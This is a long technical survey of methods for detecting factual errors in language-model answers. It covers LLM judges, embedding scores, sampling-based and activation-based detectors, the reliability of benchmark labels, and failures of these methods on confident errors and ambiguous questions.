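Extra reference material can make a judge perform worse if it is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited document was still in force. The judges had the texts and a publisher's record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations to the affected documents than they did from the texts alone, and they usually did not mention the gap. This happened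 even when the record stated only that it listed no replacement, which was true.

A label warning that the record was unverified or incomplete largely undid the damage for three of the four judges, but it also brought back the false alarms they had raised when they had only the texts. An operator who gives a judge search results or a company database should therefore say in the prompt if the material may be incomplete.

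### A judge without a source

Without a source, a judge model can only compare an answer with what it learned in training. It can catch an error if it is more accurate on the subject than the model that wrote the answer, but, as explained earlier, two models often make the same mistake.

The judge can also reject answers that became true after its training. In the earlier example of a minister who resigns, a chatbot with web search may correctly name the successor, but a judge trained before the resignation labels the answer false, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

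*RealFactBench* (2025) shows that a judge can be much less accurate on newer material. GPT-4o checked claims with 70% accuracy on material from before 2024 and 49% accuracy on material from after its training data ended. Such a drop can come from rejecting true claims or from accepting false ones. A newer model has the same problem with events after its own cut-off date. If the judge gets the same search results as the chatbot, its task is again to compare two texts.

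### Measuring the angle between question and answer

Some monitors replace the judge with a sentence encoder, a program that needs less compute. It converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a direction in space. The encoder is trained to give related texts embeddings that point in similar directions. The monitor measures the angles between the embeddings of the question, the answer and, if there is one, the source.

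Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, proposes this score for answers that should draw on a source:

grounding = angle(answer, question) / angle(answer, source)

A value below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the source, which suggests the model did not use the source. The average AUROC over five encoders was 0.805 on HaluEval, a set of questions with true answers and false answers that ChatGPT was prompted to write.

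The similarity between question and answer did even better there on its own, at 0.941, but such false answers are unusually easy to recognize. Marín also collected 212 false answers that a person wrote from memory and paired each with a true one. The true answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of these pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% of the HaluEval pairs.

The method fails when a false answer shares the vocabulary and form of the true one. Encoders learn which texts belong together, and both answers can belong with the question. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities, so they fit the question "What is the capital of Australia?" equally well.

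Marín tested this on TruthfulQA, which pairs 817 true answers with common misconceptions. Similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365, so the misconceptions tended to be closer to the question than the true answers were. A score that compares each answer with the typical direction from questions to true answers reached 0.535, indistinguishable from guessing. An NLI program, like those used to compare repeated answers, scored 0.311. Reversing the similarity score would help on TruthfulQA but would make it fail on HaluEval, where the true answers are closer to the question.

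A classifier trained on the embeddings did reach 0.731 on TruthfulQA. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers there are longer and more hedged than the false ones. If a chatbot stated its errors and its facts in the same style, such a classifier could not tell them apart. Marín proposes, as a working hypothesis and without proof, that every encoder must fail on errors of this kind.

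## How well do these monitors find errors in common tests?

The results so far come from different models, questions and labels, so they cannot show which kind of monitor works best. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Two scores are comparable only if their benchmarks define and measure errors in largely the same way. Running many detectors on the same answers gives a fairer comparison.

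OpenHalDet, published by Li and colleagues in June 2026, tested 16 detectors on the same answers. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from 17 datasets, which cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers. For the detectors that compare repeated answers, each model answered every question five more times at a temperature of 1.

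### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

The table shows AUROC averaged over all tasks, first for each family of detectors and then for the best detector in the family.

| Model | Black-box average | Gray-box average | White-box average | Best black-box | Best gray-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
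| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.627 | 0.706 | 0.757 |

The family averages are close, and on Llama 3.2 3B the gray-box detectors average slightly higher than the white-box ones. This is partly because the white-box family includes some weak methods, such as CCS, which averaged only 0.57 on both Llama models. But the best white-box detector beat every black-box and gray-box detector on all four models, by 0.04 to 0.06.

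These figures probably overstate how well the weaker detectors work. Li and colleagues looked at the test labels before deciding whether high or low values of each score meant "risky", and no AUROC in their results is below 0.5. A detector that ranked false answers as safer than true ones would therefore appear to work. An operator would need labelled answers to discover that such a score should be reversed.

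The effect is largest on small test sets. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B. If a third of them were wrong, random scores would achieve about 0.59 on average after being flipped whenever that improved the result.

### Rankings change with the task and the model

On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy, even though perplexity does not require generating extra answers. On school mathematics, semantic entropy was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

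The way OpenHalDet calculates semantic entropy may explain part of this. It weights each sampled answer by its sequence probability, which can differ greatly between long solutions. If two solutions have log-probabilities of −20 and −25, the first gets about 150 times the weight of the second. One solution can then dominate the calculation and bring the entropy close to 0, even if the five solutions reach different results.

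The next table gives the best detector that uses only the output, and the AUROC of the best detector that uses activations. LN-Entropy is the average improbability of the five sampled answers, and SAR also considers how similar the answers are in meaning. SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions, one with an NLI program and one with BERTScore, which compares sentences by their embeddings.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, output only | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Qwen3 14B, output only | Qwen3 14B, activations |
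|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | perplexity, 0.76 | 0.82 | P(True), 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | P(True), 0.73 | 0.80 | SAR, 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Summaries | SelfCheckGPT (NLI), 0.64 | 0.68 | P(True), 0.62 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | SelfCheckGPT (NLI), 0.81 | 0.84 | LN-Entropy, 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Applying theorems | SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore), 0.74 | 0.81 | P(True), 0.71 | 0.81 |
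| Code | LN-Entropy, 0.71 | 0.72 | perplexity, 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calls to software tools | perplexity, 0.83 | 0.93 | perplexity, 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Reading in many languages | SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore), 0.74 | 0.73 | perplexity, 0.74 | 0.75 |

The best output-only detector was the same for both models on only one of the eight tasks, calls to software tools. P(True) was the best detector for answers from retrieved documents on Llama 3.1 8B but scored only 0.54 on the same task with Qwen3 14B. An operator who picked a detector from a published ranking could easily end up with one that barely works on their model.

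Some of these differences are noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals that extend about 0.02 either side of the estimate on TriviaQA (1,964 test answers) and about 0.08 on XSum (200 news summaries). On HumanEval, the interval for perplexity runs from 0.30 to 0.77. Results can differ widely even between two sets of school mathematics problems. With Qwen3 14B, P(True) scored 0.64 on GSM8K and almost 1.00 on SVAMP.

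Summaries were the hardest task for both models in the table, possibly because one false detail has little effect on a single score for a long text.

### What repeated sampling costs

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with one graphics processor. The table shows each detector's time for 100 examples, averaged over four datasets, and its average AUROC on those datasets in the full test.

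| Detector | Extra model calls per answer | Seconds per 100 examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 10.9 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 1 | 174 | 0.66 |
| LN-Entropy | 5 | 435 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap between samples | 5 | 435 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 5 | 441 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 444 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA (white-box) | 0 | 4.6 | 0.72 |

LN-Entropy took almost 100 times as long as perplexity, and its AUROC was 0.03 higher. Nearly all the extra time went into generating the five answers, so a faster comparison program would save little. P(True) was slow because the model wrote about 68 tokens before giving its grade. Prompting the model for a single word would take much less time.

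The benefit of sampling depended on the task. On GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT with NLI scored 0.83 and perplexity 0.68, a gap that may justify generating the extra samples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, perplexity scored 0.74 and SelfCheckGPT with NLI 0.66.

SAPLMA looks best in this table because it is both fast and accurate, but the times exclude the time needed to label its training data. In the timing runs, which used at most 100 examples per dataset for training and testing combined, its AUROC was only 0.58. Perplexity did better with so few labelled answers.

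### What activations add to the output

In OpenHalDet, the strongest white-box detectors were trained on labelled answers from each dataset, while every black-box and gray-box detector used a fixed formula. Some of the white-box lead could therefore come from training rather than access to activations, and OpenHalDet does not show how much comes from each.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained both sides. They used five kinds of information from outside the model's activations: the identity of the answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement between samples. A simple classifier learned to predict errors from each kind, and a further classifier combined the five predictions. The researchers then added a sixth prediction, based on activations, and measured

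gain = AUROC(output and activations) − AUROC(output)

One study tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its official identifier. An answer counted as false if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other task was a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Model | Output | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
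|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Reading the activations differently raised Qwen's gain on the recall task to 0.004 as well. Activations alone scored 0.94 on that task, but most of the same information was already available from the output.

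The gains on recall are also small because there was little room for improvement. For Llama, adding activations closed about 14% of the gap between the output score and a perfect ranking on recall, and 17% on multiple choice. By that measure, activations were about equally useful on both tasks.

The recall task is unusually easy in one respect, because a classifier could learn a list of fake identifiers without detecting any uncertainty in the model. A model may invent the same identifier in response to several prompts, and the main test allowed the same identifiers to appear in both the training and test answers. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the model generated was enough for an AUROC of 0.98. Li, Ma and Wang state that they cannot tell from their data how well the method would work on identifiers it has not seen. A real identifier for the wrong weakness is also labeled correct, although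 this is a common type of error.

The multiple-choice result is more informative, but it depends on how much of the output the classifier uses. Llama's gain was 0.060 when the classifier used only the text of the chosen option, but 0.039 when it also used the model's full reply. The result also depends on the method of reading the activations. Replacing the simple classifier with a small neural network reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain from 0.029 to 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

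Activations had a much larger advantage in a medical test. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images of the digestive tract. A detector trained on activations had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93. It beat the best output-based score on every model, by 0.195 on average.

The output-based scores in that study were not trained on labelled answers, so the comparison has the same weakness as OpenHalDet's. Each image also came with 12 structured questions, and the trained detector may have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. A trained combination of output signals could also have learned this. Still, the result shows that an operator limited to ready-made scores can do much worse than one with access to activations. On one model, the best of these scores reached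 only 0.56.

### Labels based on word overlap

All these results depend on labels that say which answers are false. Researchers rarely have people check thousands of answers, so they compare each one with a reference answer automatically. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily side by side. If the sequence has m words,

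precision = m / words in the answer

recall = m / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A common rule labels an answer false if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the two texts share one word, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.29. The rule labels this correct answer false. If the reference is "12 March 1987" and the model replies "12 March 1989", ROUGE-L is 0.67, and the rule labels the wrong date true.

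In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L and one from GPT-4o-mini. People also judged 200 answers, deliberately chosen to include many on which the two sets disagreed. Agreement with the human judgments was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L.

Changing the labels sharply lowered some scores. For Mistral 7B on NQ-open, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, losing about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing (0.5). The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

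The labels did not inflate every result. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over three question sets rose slightly for both perplexity (from 0.715 to 0.725) and semantic entropy (from 0.751 to 0.760). A published result based on word overlap is therefore unreliable, and could be too high or too low.

### Answer length as a detector

Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L falls as an answer gets longer, and in one test with Mistral, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were right. Any detector that gives long answers a high risk score will therefore tend to match labels based on ROUGE-L. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC measured with these labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-open, although the repetition added no information.

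Answer length also predicted errors when GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, because false answers tended to be longer. The table shows the average AUROC across three question sets, with five example questions in the prompt.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
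| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

On Mistral, counting the tokens in one answer detected errors better than perplexity did, and the average length of ten answers scored within 0.02 of semantic entropy. Length is therefore a useful minimum standard for new detectors. A detector that relies on length may stop working if the operator tells the model to keep all its answers short.

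### Labels from a language model

Labels from a language model are better than labels based on word overlap, but they depend on the model's instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human labels for 900 answers by three open models. The human annotator looked for factual errors and could consult outside sources. Of the 900 answers, 401 were false and 499 were true.

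Seven language models labelled the same answers under different prompts. With one prompt, they judged whether the reference supported the answer, and with another, whether the answer was factually correct. A true detail missing from the reference fails only the first test.

When prompted about support, GPT-5.4 labelled 381 of the 499 true answers false. When prompted about factual correctness, it mislabelled only 76 of them but accepted 47 false answers, up from 4. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive to the prompt, mislabelling 84 true answers with the first and 54 with the second. A more capable model can therefore still produce poor labels if it is asked the wrong question.

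Valjakka and colleagues also found that the ROUGE-L threshold that best matched the human labels was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on which model wrote the answers. Earlier studies had used 0.3 or 0.5. Even at the best threshold, ROUGE-L agreed with the human labels much less than GPT-5.4 did when given the prompt about factual correctness.

Wrong labels can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Let a be the share of answers labelled false that are actually true, and b the share of answers labelled true that are actually false. If the mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's score,

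measured AUROC = 0.5 + (real AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

For GPT-5.4 with the prompt about factual correctness, a is 0.18 and b is 0.10, so a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.72. With the prompt about support, the same monitor would appear to have 0.64. Mistakes that correlate with the monitor's score, such as those caused by length, can raise the apparent AUROC instead.

OpenHalDet's labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which Valjakka and colleagues did not test. The prompt has GPT-4o-mini label an answer false if it matches a known wrong answer or "introduces fabricated facts". True additions are not explicitly penalized, but GPT-4o-mini has to decide which additions are fabricated. It also labels code by comparing the code with a reference solution, without running it. Li and colleagues describe the labels as a scalable substitute for human judgment, but the labels' error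 rate is unknown.

OpenHalDet and a study by Janiak and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with labels from GPT-4o-mini, but they ranked two detectors in opposite order. In OpenHalDet, perplexity scored 0.91 and semantic entropy 0.71. In the other study, without example questions in the prompt, perplexity scored 0.79 and semantic entropy 0.83. OpenHalDet leaves out abstentions, whereas Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations.

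The treatment of refusals may be part of the reason. A refusal in stock phrases has low perplexity, so counting it as an error makes perplexity look worse. The studies also used different prompts and different numbers of samples, five in OpenHalDet and ten in the other study.

Tests in which a detector must mark the false words in an answer are even harder to interpret. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 answers in which several people had marked the false passages. They scored one person's marks against the majority view of the others, as if that person were a detector. The average F1 was 0.65 when calculated from matching characters, and 0.29 when the start and end points had to match exactly. A detector can therefore get a low score on such a test even if it marks passages as well as a person does.

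### From small open models to frontier models

Most of OpenHalDet's results come from models far smaller than those behind current commercial chatbots. Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, using seven of the datasets, and the ranking of black-box methods changed. Stated confidence was the best black-box method on none of these seven datasets for Llama 3.2 3B, two for Llama 3.1 8B and five for Llama 3.3 70B.

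On TriviaQA, the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT with NLI fell from 0.92 on the 8B model to 0.72 on the 70B model, while that of stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Stated confidence also beat agreement between answers in the earlier trivia test of Claude Sonnet 5. OpenHalDet's general finding that sampling works better than stated confidence may therefore not apply to frontier models.

Among frontier models, its gray-box results apply only to those that still return log-probabilities. The white-box results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that activations remain useful in larger models, but how much they help varies widely by benchmark. The best white-box detector outscored the best output-based one by 0.13 on SQuAD and by less than 0.01 on ARC-Challenge.

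Testing a monitor on a frontier model also takes more questions, because the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.80 on 1,000 questions. If the model got 400 of them wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.03. If it got only 30 wrong, the margin is about 0.10, so the monitor's true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from a mediocre 0.70 to an excellent 0.90. Reducing the margin to 0.03 at that 3% error rate would take about 10,000 questions, all with reliable labels.

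## Which errors do they miss, and which true answers do they flag?

Output-based monitors mostly measure how consistently and how confidently a model answers. They tend to miss false answers that the model repeats with confidence, and to flag true answers when the output varies for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Semantic entropy can give varied true answers a higher risk score than a repeated false one.

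### The reversal in numbers

Suppose a writer died in 1978, but a model answers 1987 all ten times it is asked for the year. All ten answers have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is 0.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses an AmbigQA question about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust as an example of ambiguity. Granite is right for the continental crust, and mafic rock, such as basalt, is right for the oceanic crust. If the model gives each answer five times, the semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, although both answers are valid.

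| Question | Ten answers | In fact | Semantic entropy | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model knows | the right answer ten times | all true | 0 | passed |
| The writer's death | 1987 ten times | all false | 0 | passed (miss) |
| The most common rock | granite five times, mafic rock five times | all true | 0.69 | flagged (false alarm) |

A threshold of 0.8 would pass the answer about rocks, but the false year scored 0, the lowest possible score, so any threshold that flags it would also flag every other answer.

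Other output-based scores can fail in the same way, as perplexity did earlier with a popular myth and a correct list of films. A SelfCheckGPT-style score is 0 for the false year and 0.56 for either rock, if the comparison program treats the two rocks as contradictory. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current uncertainty methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other rather than with the facts.

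### Confident errors about known facts

A model can be confidently wrong about a fact that it gets right under a different prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such errors with nearly the same procedure:

1. The model answers a trivia question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers count the answer as known only if all six replies match the reference.
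2. They ask the question again under a different prompt and keep the cases in which the model's answer is now wrong.
3. They measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy.
4. For each measure, they choose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. They then count the wrong answers on the "certain" side.

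*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that between 10% and 40% of errors came with high certainty. Its prompts were a child's request for help with a school project and a story about two students, with deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* used 56 more natural prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate, and found that 9% to 43% of errors came with high certainty. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as certain of its errors as the smaller version.

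The table shows four of the six examples that *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives of such errors.

| Question | Answer under the first prompt | Answer under the new prompt | First-token probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | hydrogen chloride | hydrogen | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*? | Scholastic | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 | 0.00 |
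| Who played the mother in *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| What is the measure of the number of different species in an area? | biodiversity | species richness | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The last two "errors" are arguably correct. Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake, and "species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area. The researchers filtered out synonyms and near matches, but this filter cannot recognize a different valid answer. *HACK* reports a manual check of 40 supposed errors in which only one was essentially correct, so most of the labels are probably sound, though the true share of confident errors may be somewhat lower than reported.

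The 9% to 43% is also a share of a small group, the errors on questions the model knew. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer all six times for 15,829 questions and never for 7,356. The natural prompts led it into error on about 5% of the questions it knew, or roughly 825. These made up about a tenth of all errors. The two studies did not count how many of the other errors were confident.

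Confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. *HACK* compared the sets of confident errors that different prompts produced, dividing the number of errors two sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one. For Llama on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap averaged 26%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

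Training Mistral 7B to follow instructions made high-confidence errors more common. About a fifth of the original model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

A monitor is more likely to catch these errors by changing the prompt than by repeating it, because the model answers these questions correctly under another prompt. In the hydrochloric acid example, repeating the prompt gave the same wrong answer every time.

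### Errors that no rewording corrects

Other errors survive every change of prompt. Hazel Kim and colleagues studied them in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model got a question wrong, they tried up to 30 rewordings that added no hints, several versions of the instructions, and five settings for choosing tokens. They then sorted the questions into three kinds:

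- **Correctable error:** at least one variant produced the right answer.
- **Stable error:** every answer was wrong, and none expressed uncertainty.
- **Admitted uncertainty:** no answer was right, but at least one expressed uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues call stable errors "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for unstable errors, which are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they designed semantic entropy to detect them. A statement that a method "detects confabulations" can therefore mean opposite things in different papers.

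Some errors fit both definitions. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays, and perhaps no rewording would have produced the right date or an expression of doubt. The rewording test checks whether the right answer ever appears, not whether the wrong answer stays the same, so some of its "stable" errors may vary from one attempt to the next.

The researchers tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, seven of which detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The methods received only the original question. The table shows the averages for those seven, first with instructions that only asked for an answer and then with instructions that also allowed "I don't know".

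| Kind of question | Share | Missed | Risk score | Share, "I don't know" allowed | Missed | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable error | 36% | 34.2% | 0.54 | 4% | 50.4% | 0.42 |
| Correctable error | 62% | 35.6% | 0.43 | 64% | 35.9% | 0.42 |
| Admitted uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 0.61 | 32% | 30.8% | 0.57 |

Without the "I don't know" option, the detectors missed stable and correctable errors about equally often. With it, the model admitted uncertainty in place of most of the stable errors. The model never took the option for the few that remained, and the detectors missed half of these. This may be because the option mainly removed questions on which the wrong answers varied, leaving those on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

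The 50.4% figure is rough. Its standard deviation across the seven detectors is 33.5 percentage points, so one standard deviation either side spans 17% to 84%. The figure also depends on each detector's threshold.

Four of the seven detectors use the model's internal states. When Kim and colleagues grouped the detectors by type of signal, this group did best on stable errors, and the group that relied on uncertainty expressed in the output did worst. A black-box monitor may therefore miss more errors than the average suggests.

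The detectors gave their highest risk scores to questions on which the model had admitted uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because an admission of uncertainty is not a hallucination. But a question was included in this group if the model admitted uncertainty on just one variant of it. The model may still have answered the original question with a confident falsehood, in which case a high score was correct.

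Stable errors were the hardest to detect but made up few of the misses. Out of 100 questions that a model got wrong when it could answer "I don't know", the detectors would miss about 2 stable errors, 23 correctable errors and 10 questions with an admission.

"Correctable" errors are often nearly stable. For the median question of this kind, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer with Gemma, and 13% with Llama. If a monitor pools the answers to many rewordings, and 13% are right while the other 87% all give the same wrong answer, the semantic entropy is 0.39. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag this error. The label also depends on how many rewordings the researchers tried, since one more can turn a stable error into a correctable one, but never the reverse. In their tests, the labels settled after about ten rewordings.

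### Why a model repeats a false answer

A model can keep giving the same false answer because its training data often repeats it, as with a popular myth. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, call such cases "wrong knowledge" and recommend checking the answer against outside evidence, because the model's uncertainty is a weak signal. They classified 48% of the errors on TriviaQA as wrong knowledge and only 2% as unstable reasoning. They based these labels on a test of what the model knew and on repeated answers, so the labels describe the pattern of the errors but do not prove their cause.

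Outdated facts have the same effect. In the earlier example of a minister who resigns, a model without web search may name the old minister ten times out of ten.

The error can also be in the question. Kim and colleagues mention a classic experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew it was Noah. Similarly, if a user repeatedly asks a model when a writer won a prize she never won, the model's answers may give different years but all imply that she won. A SelfCheckGPT-style monitor might then flag the year but give a low risk score to the claim that she won, because every extra answer supports it.

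Finally, a wrong association can override a fact that the model has learned. Tong and colleagues asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Both men recorded for the label, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that its training data linked the label much more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart.

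They describe this as a competition between two associations, which they call keys. Under simplifying assumptions,

odds of the right answer = (frequency of right key / frequency of wrong key) × (fit of question to right key / fit of question to wrong key)

If the wrong association is 40 times as common in the training data as the right one, but the wording of the question favours the right one by two to one, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 20 (1/40 × 2). Ten samples would then all give the wrong answer about 61% of the time. The model could have learned both associations and still look almost certain of the wrong one.

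To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people with several facts in common. They then further trained three models on texts that linked one of the shared facts more often to one person than to the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more strongly that fact led the models to favor the person they had seen it with more often. From the lowest to the highest setting, the measured preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 for Ministral 3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 for Llama 3.2.

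Agreement between answers was a poor indicator of errors of this kind. On questions about scientists, covering facts that Llama 3.1 8B could demonstrably recall, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 and SelfCheckGPT had 0.59. On TriviaQA, they reached 0.71 and 0.75.

### True answers that look uncertain

Ambiguity is common in ordinary questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) drew 1,000 random questions from AmbigQA, which is based on real Google searches, and found that 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. If a model spread its answers evenly over four readings and answered each correctly, the semantic entropy would be ln 4, or 1.39. That is higher than the 1.03 in the earlier example about a writer's death, where at least half of the answers had to be wrong.

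Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops rising after level 21, so both numbers are defensible. A program trained to predict errors from semantic entropy predicted a 73.8% risk of error, even though the model's most likely answer was right. When the researchers added an estimate of how ambiguous the question was, the predicted risk fell to zero.

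A clear question can also have several right answers. If a user asks for one film with Taral Hicks and ten replies split four, three and three among three of her films, the semantic entropy is 1.09. The grouping program correctly treats the titles as different in meaning, but that difference does not show whether the answers are true.

Rare facts cause false alarms for another reason. A model may give the right answer only a moderate probability because the fact appeared only a few times in its training data. Suppose the right name has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong names have 0.1 each. The right name is by far the most likely answer, and a program that always picks the most likely token will show it to the user. But if ten samples match these probabilities exactly, the semantic entropy is 1.75.

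Sampling at a temperature of 1 exaggerates the uncertainty in this example. At 0.5, the right name would have a probability of 0.73. The effect of temperature may help explain a result in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. The models had answered some questions correctly six times out of six, mostly at a temperature of 0.5, but many of their right answers to the same questions under the new prompts had low certainty. The change of prompt may also have contributed.

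### How ambiguity weakens detection

Most tests of monitors use questions meant to have one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions and found that the scores' performance fell to nearly the level of random guessing.

Their test had to separate two reasons why answers vary: several answers may be valid, or the model may not know the answer. This required an estimate of how the answers should be distributed. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) explains that one of their datasets estimates this by counting how often each answer appears with keywords from the question in a large body of text. The estimate is only approximate, because the answer people write about most often is not necessarily the one a user wants.

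According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues also proved that scores based on agreement among repeated answers, or among several models, are guaranteed to correlate with a model's lack of knowledge only if the question is unambiguous.

A small example shows why. One model knows that granite and mafic rock are both valid answers and gives each five times. Another knows neither and gives two wrong rocks five times each. The semantic entropy is 0.69 for both. If a question has only one right answer, a five-five split means that at least half the answers are wrong. If it has two, all of them could be right. (Even without ambiguity, a correlation leaves room for exceptions, such as the writer's false year of death.)

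Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a similar pattern in five open models. On questions with little ambiguity, the models made many errors when semantic entropy was high and few when it was low. On highly ambiguous questions, the error rate was about the same whether semantic entropy was high or low.

They then gave their error predictor an estimate of each question's ambiguity. The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B as prediction rejection ratios, which measure how well a system improves its accuracy by declining the questions it ranks as riskiest. Declining questions at random scores 0, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

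| Uncertainty scores used | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, with ambiguity estimate | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, with ambiguity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| All six scores together | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The estimate helped semantic entropy considerably but added little once the predictor had all six scores. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tested on the same questions they used to choose their settings. Ambiguity is also hard to recognize. For Qwen3 14B, the ambiguity estimate had an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

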